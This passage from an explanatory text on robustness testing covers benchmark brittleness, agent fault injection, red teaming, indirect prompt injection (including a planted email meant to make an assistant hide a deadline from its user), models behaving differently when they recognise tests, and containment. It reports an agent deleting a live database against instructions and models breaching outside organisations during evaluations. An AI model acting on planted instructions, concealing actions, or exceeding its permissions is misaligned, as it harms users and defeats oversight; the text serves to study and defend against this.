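The changes may also have made the questions harder to understand, even if the answers stayed the same. *Brittlebench*'s default setting gives each word a 50% chance of typos, and people would probably make more mistakes on such text too. The human experts judged whether the questions still contained the necessary information, but they didn't try to answer them under the same conditions as the models. Some questions may also have become unanswerable. If 6% did, and a model could only guess among four options on those, a score of 79% would fall by about three points, which is a substantial part of the loss from typos.

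Changed inputs can also make a program harder to follow, such as by making a loop run more times. Across all 14 models in the CruxEval study, accuracy averaged 59% when a function made at most one decision as it ran and 34% when it made more than 27. But Gemini did slightly better on the changed inputs than on the originals, so they can't have been much harder for a model that could follow the functions. Greater difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.2's 20-point loss.

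Padding provides the clearest evidence of brittleness. Quotation marks around a question obscure none of its text and wouldn't trouble a person, but adding them lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by more than 16 points. Typos also lower scores, but it's less clear how much of that drop reflects brittleness and how much comes from the typos making questions harder or broken.

Gemini's results show that a model can keep a high score on a public benchmark when the questions are changed. Earlier findings are mixed. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites Singh and colleagues, who found that many models coped surprisingly well with spelling errors, synonyms and mistakes from scanned text. It also cites Bogavelli and colleagues, who found that changes to format, word order or language could lower scores by up to 40 points, and that smaller models were sometimes more consistent than larger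 ones. Models released later in 2026 may do better or worse, and a developer would need to repeat the tests on them to find out.

### Mistakes carried into the next step

When a model works on a longer task, each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake in one step becomes an unexpected input to the next. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested this by asking 13 models to complete partly finished solutions to GSM8K problems. They corrupted the solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each. One corrupted solution included the error 9 × 4 = 15.

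Small models tended to build on such arithmetic errors, and their accuracy fell by 50 to 60%, while the accuracy of larger models fell much less. Small models' accuracy fell by about 10% when steps were missing or when a false claim was added about what the problem's author thought, and larger models did only slightly better. Irrelevant extra steps reduced accuracy by 0 to 6%.

Changing units lowered scores even though the calculations remained correct. A solution might convert 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds when the question asked for hours. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5%. With 100 problems, a loss of five points is only five problems, so the small differences between models aren't reliable. But the loss from arithmetic errors is too large to be due to sampling chance. That loss is a reason to check an agent's intermediate results before it acts on them, especially if it uses a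 small model.

### Fault injection and chaos engineering

An agent can also receive bad data from outside. A search may return nothing, a website may take too long to respond, or a database may change its date format. Testers can cause such problems deliberately, a practice called fault injection. It is much older than AI agents, and engineers use it on hardware and software to see how the rest of a system behaves when one part fails.

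Chaos engineering applies fault injection to services that people are using. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) traces it to Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey program switched off the company's own servers at random. In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of films that start playing each second, and predict that it will stay steady. They cause a fault that affects a small share of users and watch the measure. If it falls, they stop the experiment and repair the weakness. Testing a live service exposes problems that a laboratory copy might lack, but some customers may suffer if the prediction is wrong.

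This risk is harder to limit with agents, because an agent can cause damage as well as fail at its task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Testers therefore usually give agents simulated tools, so that a wrong purchase costs nothing.

Even occasional faults matter in long tasks. Suppose one tool call in five fails, and an agent recovers from 80% of the failures. Each call then has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of ruining the task. If faults strike independently, the chance that at least one does so is

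1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

for a task with five calls, and about 56% for one with 20. An agent that seems robust in short tests may therefore be unreliable in longer work.

### Measuring an agent's robustness

Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness by running the same tasks with and without perturbations. For tool faults, the score is

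R = accuracy with faults/accuracy without faults,

with a maximum of 1. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 when its tools sometimes fail, its score is 0.9. They calculate similar scores for reworded instructions and for harmless changes to the agent's surroundings, such as reordered data fields or renamed settings. They leave out deliberate attacks, such as instructions that an adversary hides in the data.

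With this ratio, evaluators can compare agents' robustness separately from their general ability. An agent that falls from 40% to 36% also scores 0.9, even though it fails most of its tasks with or without faults, so the score is useful only alongside the original accuracy. Capping the score at 1 also biases it slightly downward, because unlucky losses lower the score but lucky gains can't raise it above 1. For example, if an agent had an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each task and faults had no effect on it, its score over 100 tasks would still average about 0.97. A score slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence of brittleness.

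The Princeton researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which combines robustness, consistency, and predictability (how well an agent predicts its own failures). They think consistency and predictability, not robustness, most urgently need research. An agent that gets different results on the same task from one day to the next may be a more pressing problem than one that can't handle a timeout.

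They keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would look excellent on average. Averaging also hid Cliff's collapse at a tilt of four degrees.

### Agents with failing tools

Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The test program injects faults into tool calls at random, affecting about 15 to 20% of calls in the main experiment. A faulty call returns either altered data or an error message, such as a timeout or a notice that the agent has made too many requests. The agent succeeds if the simulated system ends in the right state, for example with a confirmed reservation for the right passenger, regardless of the steps it took.

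The experiment compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, while Reflexion also reviews its failures and revises its plan. Faults reduced ReAct's success by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, compared with 35 of 52 for Reflexion. Gupta suggests that reflection may make the effects of faults worse. That is plausible, since Reflexion made more extra calls after each fault, and each extra call can encounter another fault. But if the two designs were equally good at recovering, a gap this large in their recovery rates would occur by chance about one time in eight.

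Some of the benchmark's other conclusions have even weaker support. Limits on the number of requests did the most harm of any fault, but the difference from a mixture of faults was only 2.5 percentage points, or two of the 80 trials run for each type. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also several generations old, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current agents.

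The largest drop that Gupta emphasises, from 96.9% to 88.1% for agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from changes to the task descriptions, including paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The 96.9% comes from 160 trials with the original descriptions. Only five failed, although half had injected faults, so faults did little damage when the wording was unchanged. Much of the loss from faults may have come from trials that also changed the wording, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. A tester who injected faults only into tasks with standard wording could miss failures that require both conditions, as with pairs of radio tones.

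A fairer comparison would give every agent the same faults. In Gupta's experiment, the two designs met different numbers of faults because chance and their own actions determined when faults occurred. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares ways of managing an agent under matched faults in its tools, context and output. It first tests whether targeted recovery helps under controlled conditions, and then whether it still works when a live model chooses the tools and writes the answers. A recovery method could pass the first test and fail the second if the model did not use the repaired data or called the wrong tool.

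Simulated faults can also be easier to handle than real ones. In Gupta's procedure, a call that times out never runs, so the agent can always retry safely. In a real booking system, the reservation may go through before the reply is lost, and an agent that retries will then book twice. A tester can reproduce this by running the tool, discarding its reply and returning a timeout. The final check must then count the reservations, because a check that looks only for a confirmed booking would pass an agent that had made two.

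## Red teaming: unexpected inputs chosen by an adversary

Tool faults happen by accident, so they seldom do the most harm possible, but an adversary can look for the most harmful input. Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as an adversary to find weaknesses. The testers start from something an adversary might want, such as a customer's private data, and look for any input that gets it.

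A hypothetical airline has an AI agent that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds. A fuzzer would send the agent thousands of malformed messages, chosen without an adversary's goal in mind, and record any crashes. A benchmark would test the agent on a fixed set of questions about the refund policy. Penetration testers would usually work within a fixed scope, such as checking the login page and the servers for known kinds of weakness. A red team would try to get a refund for a flight that nobody booked, whether through an odd message, a false document or a gap in the approval process.

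In practice these activities overlap. Red teams use fuzzers, and anyone can add a red team's successful inputs to a benchmark. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's work, points out that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that are already defined, while red teams can find new ones.

### From war games to language models

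*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s by having independent teams attack classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up red teams with the broader job of challenging their own side's assumptions.

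AI red teams came later. Microsoft formed its own in 2018, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The US Air Force had nothing similar in September 2021, when Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, its deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber operations, spoke at a conference. Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* reported that O'Brien described a conversation with Rena DeHenre, an intelligence officer who had returned from a fellowship at MIT. DeHenre asked which organisation she could join to defend the service's algorithms, and O'Brien told her that no such organisation existed.

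In *Why the Department of Defense Should Create an AI Red Team*, DeHenre called for a central team, led and staffed by the department, to attack its algorithms and recommend improvements. The obstacle was a shortage of technical talent, which a national commission had recently pointed out. DeHenre suggested hiring outside experts at first and pairing them with experienced military operators, who would understand what a successful attack could do to a mission.

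The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) later recommended closely linking red teaming to the Air Force's ordinary testing, so that test engineers can check systems against the attacks a red team discovers. This doesn't work when an adversary has tampered with a model's training data to make it misbehave only when a secret trigger appears, because nobody can test every possible trigger. For this case, the National Academies proposed simulating such an attack and checking whether the system's monitors detect the failure.

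Few people in AI outside the military and cybersecurity knew of red teaming when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise up to that time.

### An exercise from start to finish

The organisers first decide which adversary the team will imitate, including its goals, knowledge and resources. For the airline, it might be one customer with a free afternoon or a criminal group with a thousand stolen accounts. The group could plausibly spend a month developing an input, but the customer probably would not. Microsoft's team describes each finding in terms of the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user who accidentally causes the same failure an adversary would.

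The organisers then decide how much access the testers get. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's parameters, and grey-box access falls in between. More access helps a team find more in the time it has, although some of its findings may depend on knowledge that real attackers lack. The organisers also decide whether to test the model alone or with the product's safety filters on, as customers use it.

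Outside testers may still depend on the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the testers choose their own methods and the developer records their inputs only if both sides agree. However, the developer's experts rate how harmful the outputs are and write the reports.

The airline's team needs both someone who understands refunds and someone who understands language models. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most red teamers at AI companies know little about law, ethics, history or other cultures, and that most testing is in English. A public exercise attracts a wider range of people, but a few of them may make many of the attempts. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where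 people try to break language models in set challenges. One user made 37,698 of the attempts, or about 18%, and 41% of users never solved a challenge.

After the search, someone has to decide which attempts succeeded. The airline can find an improper refund in its payment records, but it may take a doctor to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. The success rate also depends on whether the scorer counts attempts or challenges. On Crucible, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard measure of success, so a percentage means little unless the report also defines an attempt.

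A red team's report should include each successful input, the system's version and settings, the harm the input could do and how often it works when repeated. It should also describe the team's failed attempts and how long the team spent, because finding nothing in three months is better evidence of robustness than finding nothing in an afternoon.

### What people and programs add

Programs can make far more attempts than people. On Crucible, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8.0. Mulla and colleagues compared success by user-challenge pair, and counted a pair as automated if the user ran a program at any point.

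| Approach | Pairings | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Program and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual work only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

The two automated groups together solved 69.5%. On one challenge, about nine of 16 users with programs succeeded, and none of the 17 who worked by hand did. But on the most popular challenge, people working by hand did slightly better, 33% compared with 27%.

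These figures probably exaggerate how much automation helps. People who can write such programs are likely to be more skilled to begin with. The method of sorting sessions also favoured programs, because it labelled any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who lost interest after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably mislabels some manual sessions as automated. They work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

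Successful users who worked by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used programs. These medians aren't a fair comparison of speed, since few users would write a program for a challenge they could solve in two minutes. People learn from each reply. One user extracted a secret on the twelfth try by turning the request into a game, while a program working on a different challenge needed 614 attempts.

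Bullwinkel and colleagues drew on more than 80 red-teaming operations covering over 100 Microsoft products. Their team built a tool, PyRIT, to generate inputs in bulk and score the replies, which helps because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. They still found people essential for judging answers about specialised subjects such as medicine, deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress, and testing in other languages and cultures. The safety training of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models was only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well when the team tested the models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Because real attackers are more likely to use simple methods than gradient searches, the team recommended testing with simple methods.

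People and programs are hard to compare by success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that the average for people includes beginners and participants who submit the same thing repeatedly, so it understates what a skilled attacker can do. A program may have a very low success rate but still find more weaknesses per hour because it makes thousands of times as many attempts. A fairer comparison uses the effort needed to find each distinct failure, which Redwood estimated for its injury classifier.

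Most of this evidence favours using both manual and automated red teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, because manual work is slow, expensive and difficult to scale. Automation can also reduce the hours red teamers spend reading harmful material, which can distress them much as it distresses content moderators.

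### Hostile instructions in an agent's data

An agent receives its user's instructions as text, and it reads emails, web pages and files the same way. An adversary can plant an instruction in one of these, hoping the agent will follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It differs from the tool faults in the last section because the data may be well formed and the tool may work as intended. The user does nothing wrong either. Microsoft's red team has used planted instructions in several operations to change a model's behaviour and to extract private data.

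The security company Gray Swan ran a competition with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. It is the largest published test of agents in which attackers also had to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, attackers planted an email meant to make an assistant hide a message about an urgent contract deadline.

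In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action. A language model graded the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. The organisers chose that threshold based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so a company's reputation could not affect how hard they tried.

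Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by those that operate a screen (3.1%) and those that write code (2.5%). General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a set of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

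Even a low success rate can matter if an adversary can keep trying. The table gives the chance of at least one success, assuming each attempt independently succeeds with the same probability p.

| Attempts | p = 0.5% | p = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 show. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, roughly 324 per scenario. If the scenarios had been equally difficult and had drawn equal numbers of attempts, about seven would have had no successful attempts, but 24 had none. All the successes were in the other 13, so the average success rate of 0.5% understates the danger in those scenarios and overstates it in the rest.

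Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, because participants could read the whole conversation first and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. However, participants could not plant a second message after seeing how the agent reacted to the first, and a more skilled group might have done better with the same information. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning. In a later rerun of successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it.

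The rerun also showed that attacks that work on a weak model may not work on a strong one. Of the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that tests a weak substitute may therefore find many failures but miss the ones that matter for its actual target. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the same model they had first worked on, so a report should include how often an input works.

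Results from an earlier competition suggest that planted instructions are more dangerous than hostile messages from the user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates of 27.1% for these indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. These rates are not comparable with those of the later competition. The 2025 paper counts about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but gives an overall rate of 12.7%, so that rate must have a smaller denominator. The choice of denominator makes a similar difference in the later competition, where the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging.

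### The model and the system around it

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. Military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly attack a finished model and neglect the software, people and procedures around it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start by asking whether a product needs AI at all, then examine its design, data, development, release and maintenance until it is retired.

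The airline shows why the surrounding system matters. Suppose its agent gives in to 0.5% of hostile messages but can refund $2,000 without approval. A rival's agent gives in to 8.5% but can refund only $50. If each receives 1,000 hostile messages, the expected losses are

1,000 × 0.005 × $2,000 = $10,000 for the airline

1,000 × 0.085 × $50 = $4,250 for the rival.

A red team that tested only the models would conclude that the rival had the bigger problem.

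The National Academies observed that traditional threats to software and networks frequently outweigh the new ones AI introduces. One of Microsoft's red-team operations found a serious weakness in an AI application for processing video, caused by an outdated piece of conventional software.

Microsoft's record, however, suggests that red teaming is less narrow in practice than the criticism implies. According to SC Media, models made up only 24% of the products its team tested. The rest were applications and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants (15%). But Microsoft is only one company, and its large, experienced team is hardly typical.

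Concentrating on models can also be worthwhile, because one flawed model can end up in thousands of products. In Gray Swan's competition, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who finds such a flaw early can protect many customers. Yet Dziemian and colleagues came closer to Majumdar and colleagues' view, arguing that training models to resist attacks is not enough and that designers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted data from controlling their actions.

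If red teaming is defined so broadly that it includes every question about whether and how to build a product, it becomes hard to distinguish from general risk management, and a company can claim to have done it without attacking anything. Majumdar and colleagues present an argument and a framework but no experiment showing that broader exercises prevent more harm. They acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI and that much of the necessary software doesn't exist yet.

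Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". This applies to both broad and narrow exercises. The case for testing whole systems is strongest for agents, because the damage an agent can do depends so much on its permissions.

### European and American requirements

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. These are risks that could affect the whole EU market or spread widely through products built on a model. The European Commission presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though this threshold is under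 review. Article 55 sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists red teaming among the code's methods for evaluating each risk, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the strength of the tests must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Developers must also send a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release and update it as the risks change, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

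The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models, not to the AI systems that companies build with them. Majumdar and colleagues object to this division. The chapter does tell developers to consider the software likely to surround a model. But a developer can't foresee every permission an airline might give its agent, so the airline still has to test its own system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on red teaming, which is voluntary for private companies. Its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes exercises in which a red team simulates an adversary's attempts to break into an organisation's systems under agreed rules of engagement. Majumdar and colleagues cite its advice that such exercises should reflect real-world conditions. The catalogue covers information systems in general, and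 NIST published a separate profile for generative AI in July 2024. The profile recommends red teaming by experts, members of the public or both. It cautions that the results depend on the team's background and expertise, and that organisations should analyse them further before basing decisions on them.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of a language model can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental training run in which a model increasingly mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that awareness of being tested made models less likely to misbehave covertly.

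Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 0.98 × 10%, or 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, although the model behaves no better in ordinary use. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or may write that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway.

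Leaving out the tests that a model recognises only partly solves the problem, because the most dangerous scenarios may also look the most artificial, and the remaining tests would be mostly mild. It is better to report results with and without the recognised tests, and to make the tests more realistic. Gray Swan's organisers, for example, built their coding scenarios from real software projects and records of coding agents at work. Testers can also use a separate model to tell test conversations from real ones, then remove whatever gives the tests away. The EU's code requires developers to minimise deception by models during evaluation, but no one yet has a reliable way to confirm that a model believes a test is real.

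### Permission and containment

A red team needs permission from the owner of every system it may affect. The airline can authorise an attack on its own agent but not on the bank that processes its refunds. A written agreement should name the systems in scope, the forbidden actions and the person who can stop the exercise. Majumdar and colleagues also recommend legal protection for outside researchers who follow such rules in good faith, because fear of a lawsuit may discourage them from looking for flaws or reporting them.

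Permission to test an AI agent isn't enough, because the agent can cause harm during the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These organisations had not agreed to take part, and authorised testing is supposed to prevent such harm to outsiders.

Testers can contain an agent with an isolated network that blocks every outside connection except those the test needs. Telling the agent to stay within the test is not enough, because agents sometimes disregard instructions, as Replit's assistant did when it deleted a live database. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the EU's code calls for isolated environments to reduce the risk that a model will copy itself out of its developer's control. Invented targets should not share a name or address with a real company, and passwords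 in the test should work nowhere else. Before the agent starts, testers can check for gaps in the isolation by running a harmless program that tries to reach the outside world.

Strict isolation can make a test easier to recognise, since an agent may notice that most websites don't load. Testers can reduce this problem by serving saved copies of real web pages inside the isolated network. The agent can then read realistic pages, but anything it sends stays inside the test.

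## From a found failure to a repaired system

Finding a crash with a fuzzer or a failure through red teaming makes a system safer only if someone repairs the underlying weakness. In ordinary software, one repair can fix a fault for every input that triggers it, including inputs nobody has tried, but a repair to a neural network usually covers far fewer of the inputs that cause a failure.

### From a crash to a permanent test

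Suppose a file of 100,000 random characters crashes tsort, the sorting program from Miller's tests. Most of those characters have nothing to do with the crash, so the programmer first looks for the smallest file that still causes it. A program called a reducer deletes half the file and runs tsort again. If tsort still crashes, the reducer keeps the shorter file. If not, it restores that half and tries deleting the other. It then tries quarters, eighths and so on, until removing any one character stops the crash. With a sanitizer to catch small overruns, it might end with a single word of 51 characters, which shows the programmer that the input overran the 50-character space in the code. The reducer also has to check that each crash is the original one, because a shorter file may trigger a different fault.

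Some failing inputs can be shrunk further than others. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) describe a hang in bison, a tool for writing compilers, on a file containing only a carriage return. They also found that the assembler `as` hung on 8.8 megabytes of random text. The cause was a label whose position depended on itself, which takes only three lines to write. But the number of times the assembler tries to resolve such a loop grows with the square of the file's length. It should stop almost at once on a three-line file, but the researchers estimated that it would take nearly a year on theirs.

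The programmer then traces and corrects the fault. Doubling tsort's space to 100 characters would let it process the saved file, but a word of 101 characters would cause the same fault. Checking the length of every word repairs the fault for words of any length.

Finally, the programmer adds the reduced file to the program's permanent tests, which run after every later change, so the fault can't return unnoticed. Running the fuzzer again also helps, because one fault can hide another. When Miller's group repeated its experiment in 1995, it concluded that several of the bugs it found had probably existed in 1990, hidden by others that crashed the programs first.

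### Repeating the Unix experiment

That repeat was the first of four, which together give a rough check on whether publishing failures makes software more reliable. For *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues tested more than 80 programs on nine Unix systems with the random streams from 1990 and new ones. The table's results for graphical programs come from tests with random but valid clicks and key presses.

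| Year and system | Kind of program | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, seven commercial Unix systems | Command-line | 23% on average |
| 1995, Linux | Command-line | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| 1995, GNU free software | Command-line | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| 1995, SunOS | Graphical | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| 2000, Windows NT | Graphical | 45% |
| 2000, Windows 2000 | Graphical | 64% |
| 2006, macOS | Command-line | 10 of 135 (7%) |
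| 2006, macOS | Graphical | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| 2020, Linux | Command-line | 9 of 74 (12%) |
| 2020, macOS | Command-line | 12 of 76 (16%) |
| 2020, FreeBSD | Command-line | 15 of 78 (19%) |

Over the first five years, the failure rate fell on all three systems tested in both early studies, from 29% to 23% on SunOS, from 33% to 18% on HP-UX and from 24% to 20% on AIX. But about 40% of the bugs reported in 1990 were still in the code in exactly the same form.

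The Windows tests covered 33 applications, according to Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing In The Year 2000* (2019). In *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications*, Forrester and Miller (2000) also sent the applications raw random messages, which no mouse or keyboard could produce, and every application crashed or hung. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) reported the worst result for graphical programs in the series.

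Command-line programs appear to have become less reliable since 1995 on Linux and since 2006 on macOS, but the comparison is weak because the 2020 tests used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes, while the earlier studies used at most 100 kilobytes. Three of the nine Linux failures in 2020 required inputs larger than 100 kilobytes. Without those three, the Linux failure rate is 6 of 74, or 8%, about the same as in 1995.

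The choice of programs also affects the failure rate. Of the 135 command-line programs in the macOS study, 54 had also been in the 1995 Linux test. Six of those failed (11%), compared with four of the other 81 (5%), so a different mix would have changed the overall 7%. Programs also disappear or change owners over 25 years, and two systems may use the same name for different programs. On a Mac, for example, the gcc command runs a different compiler, clang.

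The studies suggest that individual repairs last. Five programs that had failed in earlier studies failed again in 2020, but none for the same reason.

### Why a free test changed so little

Most of these faults were easy to fix. In ctags, a program that indexes source code, a loop with no length check was a few lines above a similar loop that had one. The unchecked loop appears to date from 1994. Miller's lists of bugs gave the file and line number of each error, and by 1995 people had downloaded over 2,000 copies of his tools and these lists.

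In 1995, Miller and colleagues suspected that large companies overlooked small utilities because maintaining them brought little recognition. Users of those utilities sent bug reports to an anonymous address and might wait a year for a repair. Many GNU programs listed a named person's address, and users could read the source code and fix bugs themselves. These differences might explain why GNU did better, but nobody measured their effect.

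Miller later said in InternetNews' *Fuzzing at 18* that companies make software only as reliable as the market demands, because people expect bug fixes as free updates but pay for new features. Some developers told his group that random input was unrealistic and the bugs weren't worth fixing. Miller, Cooksey and Moore replied that attackers look for this kind of bug.

Repairs can also take a long time to reach users. By 2020 programmers had corrected some of the faults, including one in the debugger gdb from 1998, but the operating systems still came with older versions. Different systems often have their own separately maintained copies of a program, so repairing one copy doesn't fix the others.

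The 2020 study no longer found crashes from division by zero, from character codes that turned into negative numbers, or from input functions that accept text of any length. Array errors remained common, partly because most of these programs are written in C, which doesn't check array lengths automatically. Rust, a newer language, does check them, and of 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, none crashed and three hung, at least two because of slow algorithms. Changing the language can therefore prevent one kind of error, even in future code, but the programs still need testing for other kinds.

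### Training on the worst case

A neural network has no equivalent of the missing length check. If Cliff, the brittle crate reader, misreads a label tilted by four degrees, its code is still multiplying and adding as its programmers intended. The error comes from the combined effect of many learned parameters. The network uses the same parameters to read level photographs, so a change that corrects one answer may spoil others.

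Developers therefore usually repair a network by training it further on the inputs it got wrong. In adversarial training, they search for new harmful inputs throughout training. In the standard form for images, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ a perturbation no larger than ε, and J the loss. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The two steps alternate because each adjustment changes which perturbation is worst.

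Suppose one set of parameters has an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 5 on the worst perturbed ones, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would lead to the first set and adversarial training to the second, even though the second set's loss on clean images is three times as high. The network that Yin and colleagues tested after training on worst-case perturbations also did worse on brightened images than an ordinarily trained network.

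The method also takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training when it uses a ten-step gradient search, because each update needs ten gradient calculations to find the perturbations and one more to adjust the parameters. Developers can reduce the computing with a shorter search, but the network may then learn to resist only that search. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) lengthened the test search from 10 steps to as many as 500, and the accuracy of networks trained with two earlier methods fell sharply.

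Protection may not extend to other kinds of perturbation either. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a defence for language models that focuses on readable hostile prompts. On one model, it reduced the success rates of two attacks of that kind from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. A third attack, which uses gradients and usually produces unreadable text, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%.

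### The ring of stones that beat KataGo

The board game Go allows unusually thorough testing of such repairs. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. Computers can play millions of games, and testers have no oracle problem because the score determines who won.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to the network's parameters.

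The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It left a few weak stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under KataGo's computer rules, KataGo got no points for the territory that still held those stones. The researchers fixed this with a rule in ordinary code that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The repaired KataGo won about 46% of its games against the original, so the rule weakened it only slightly.

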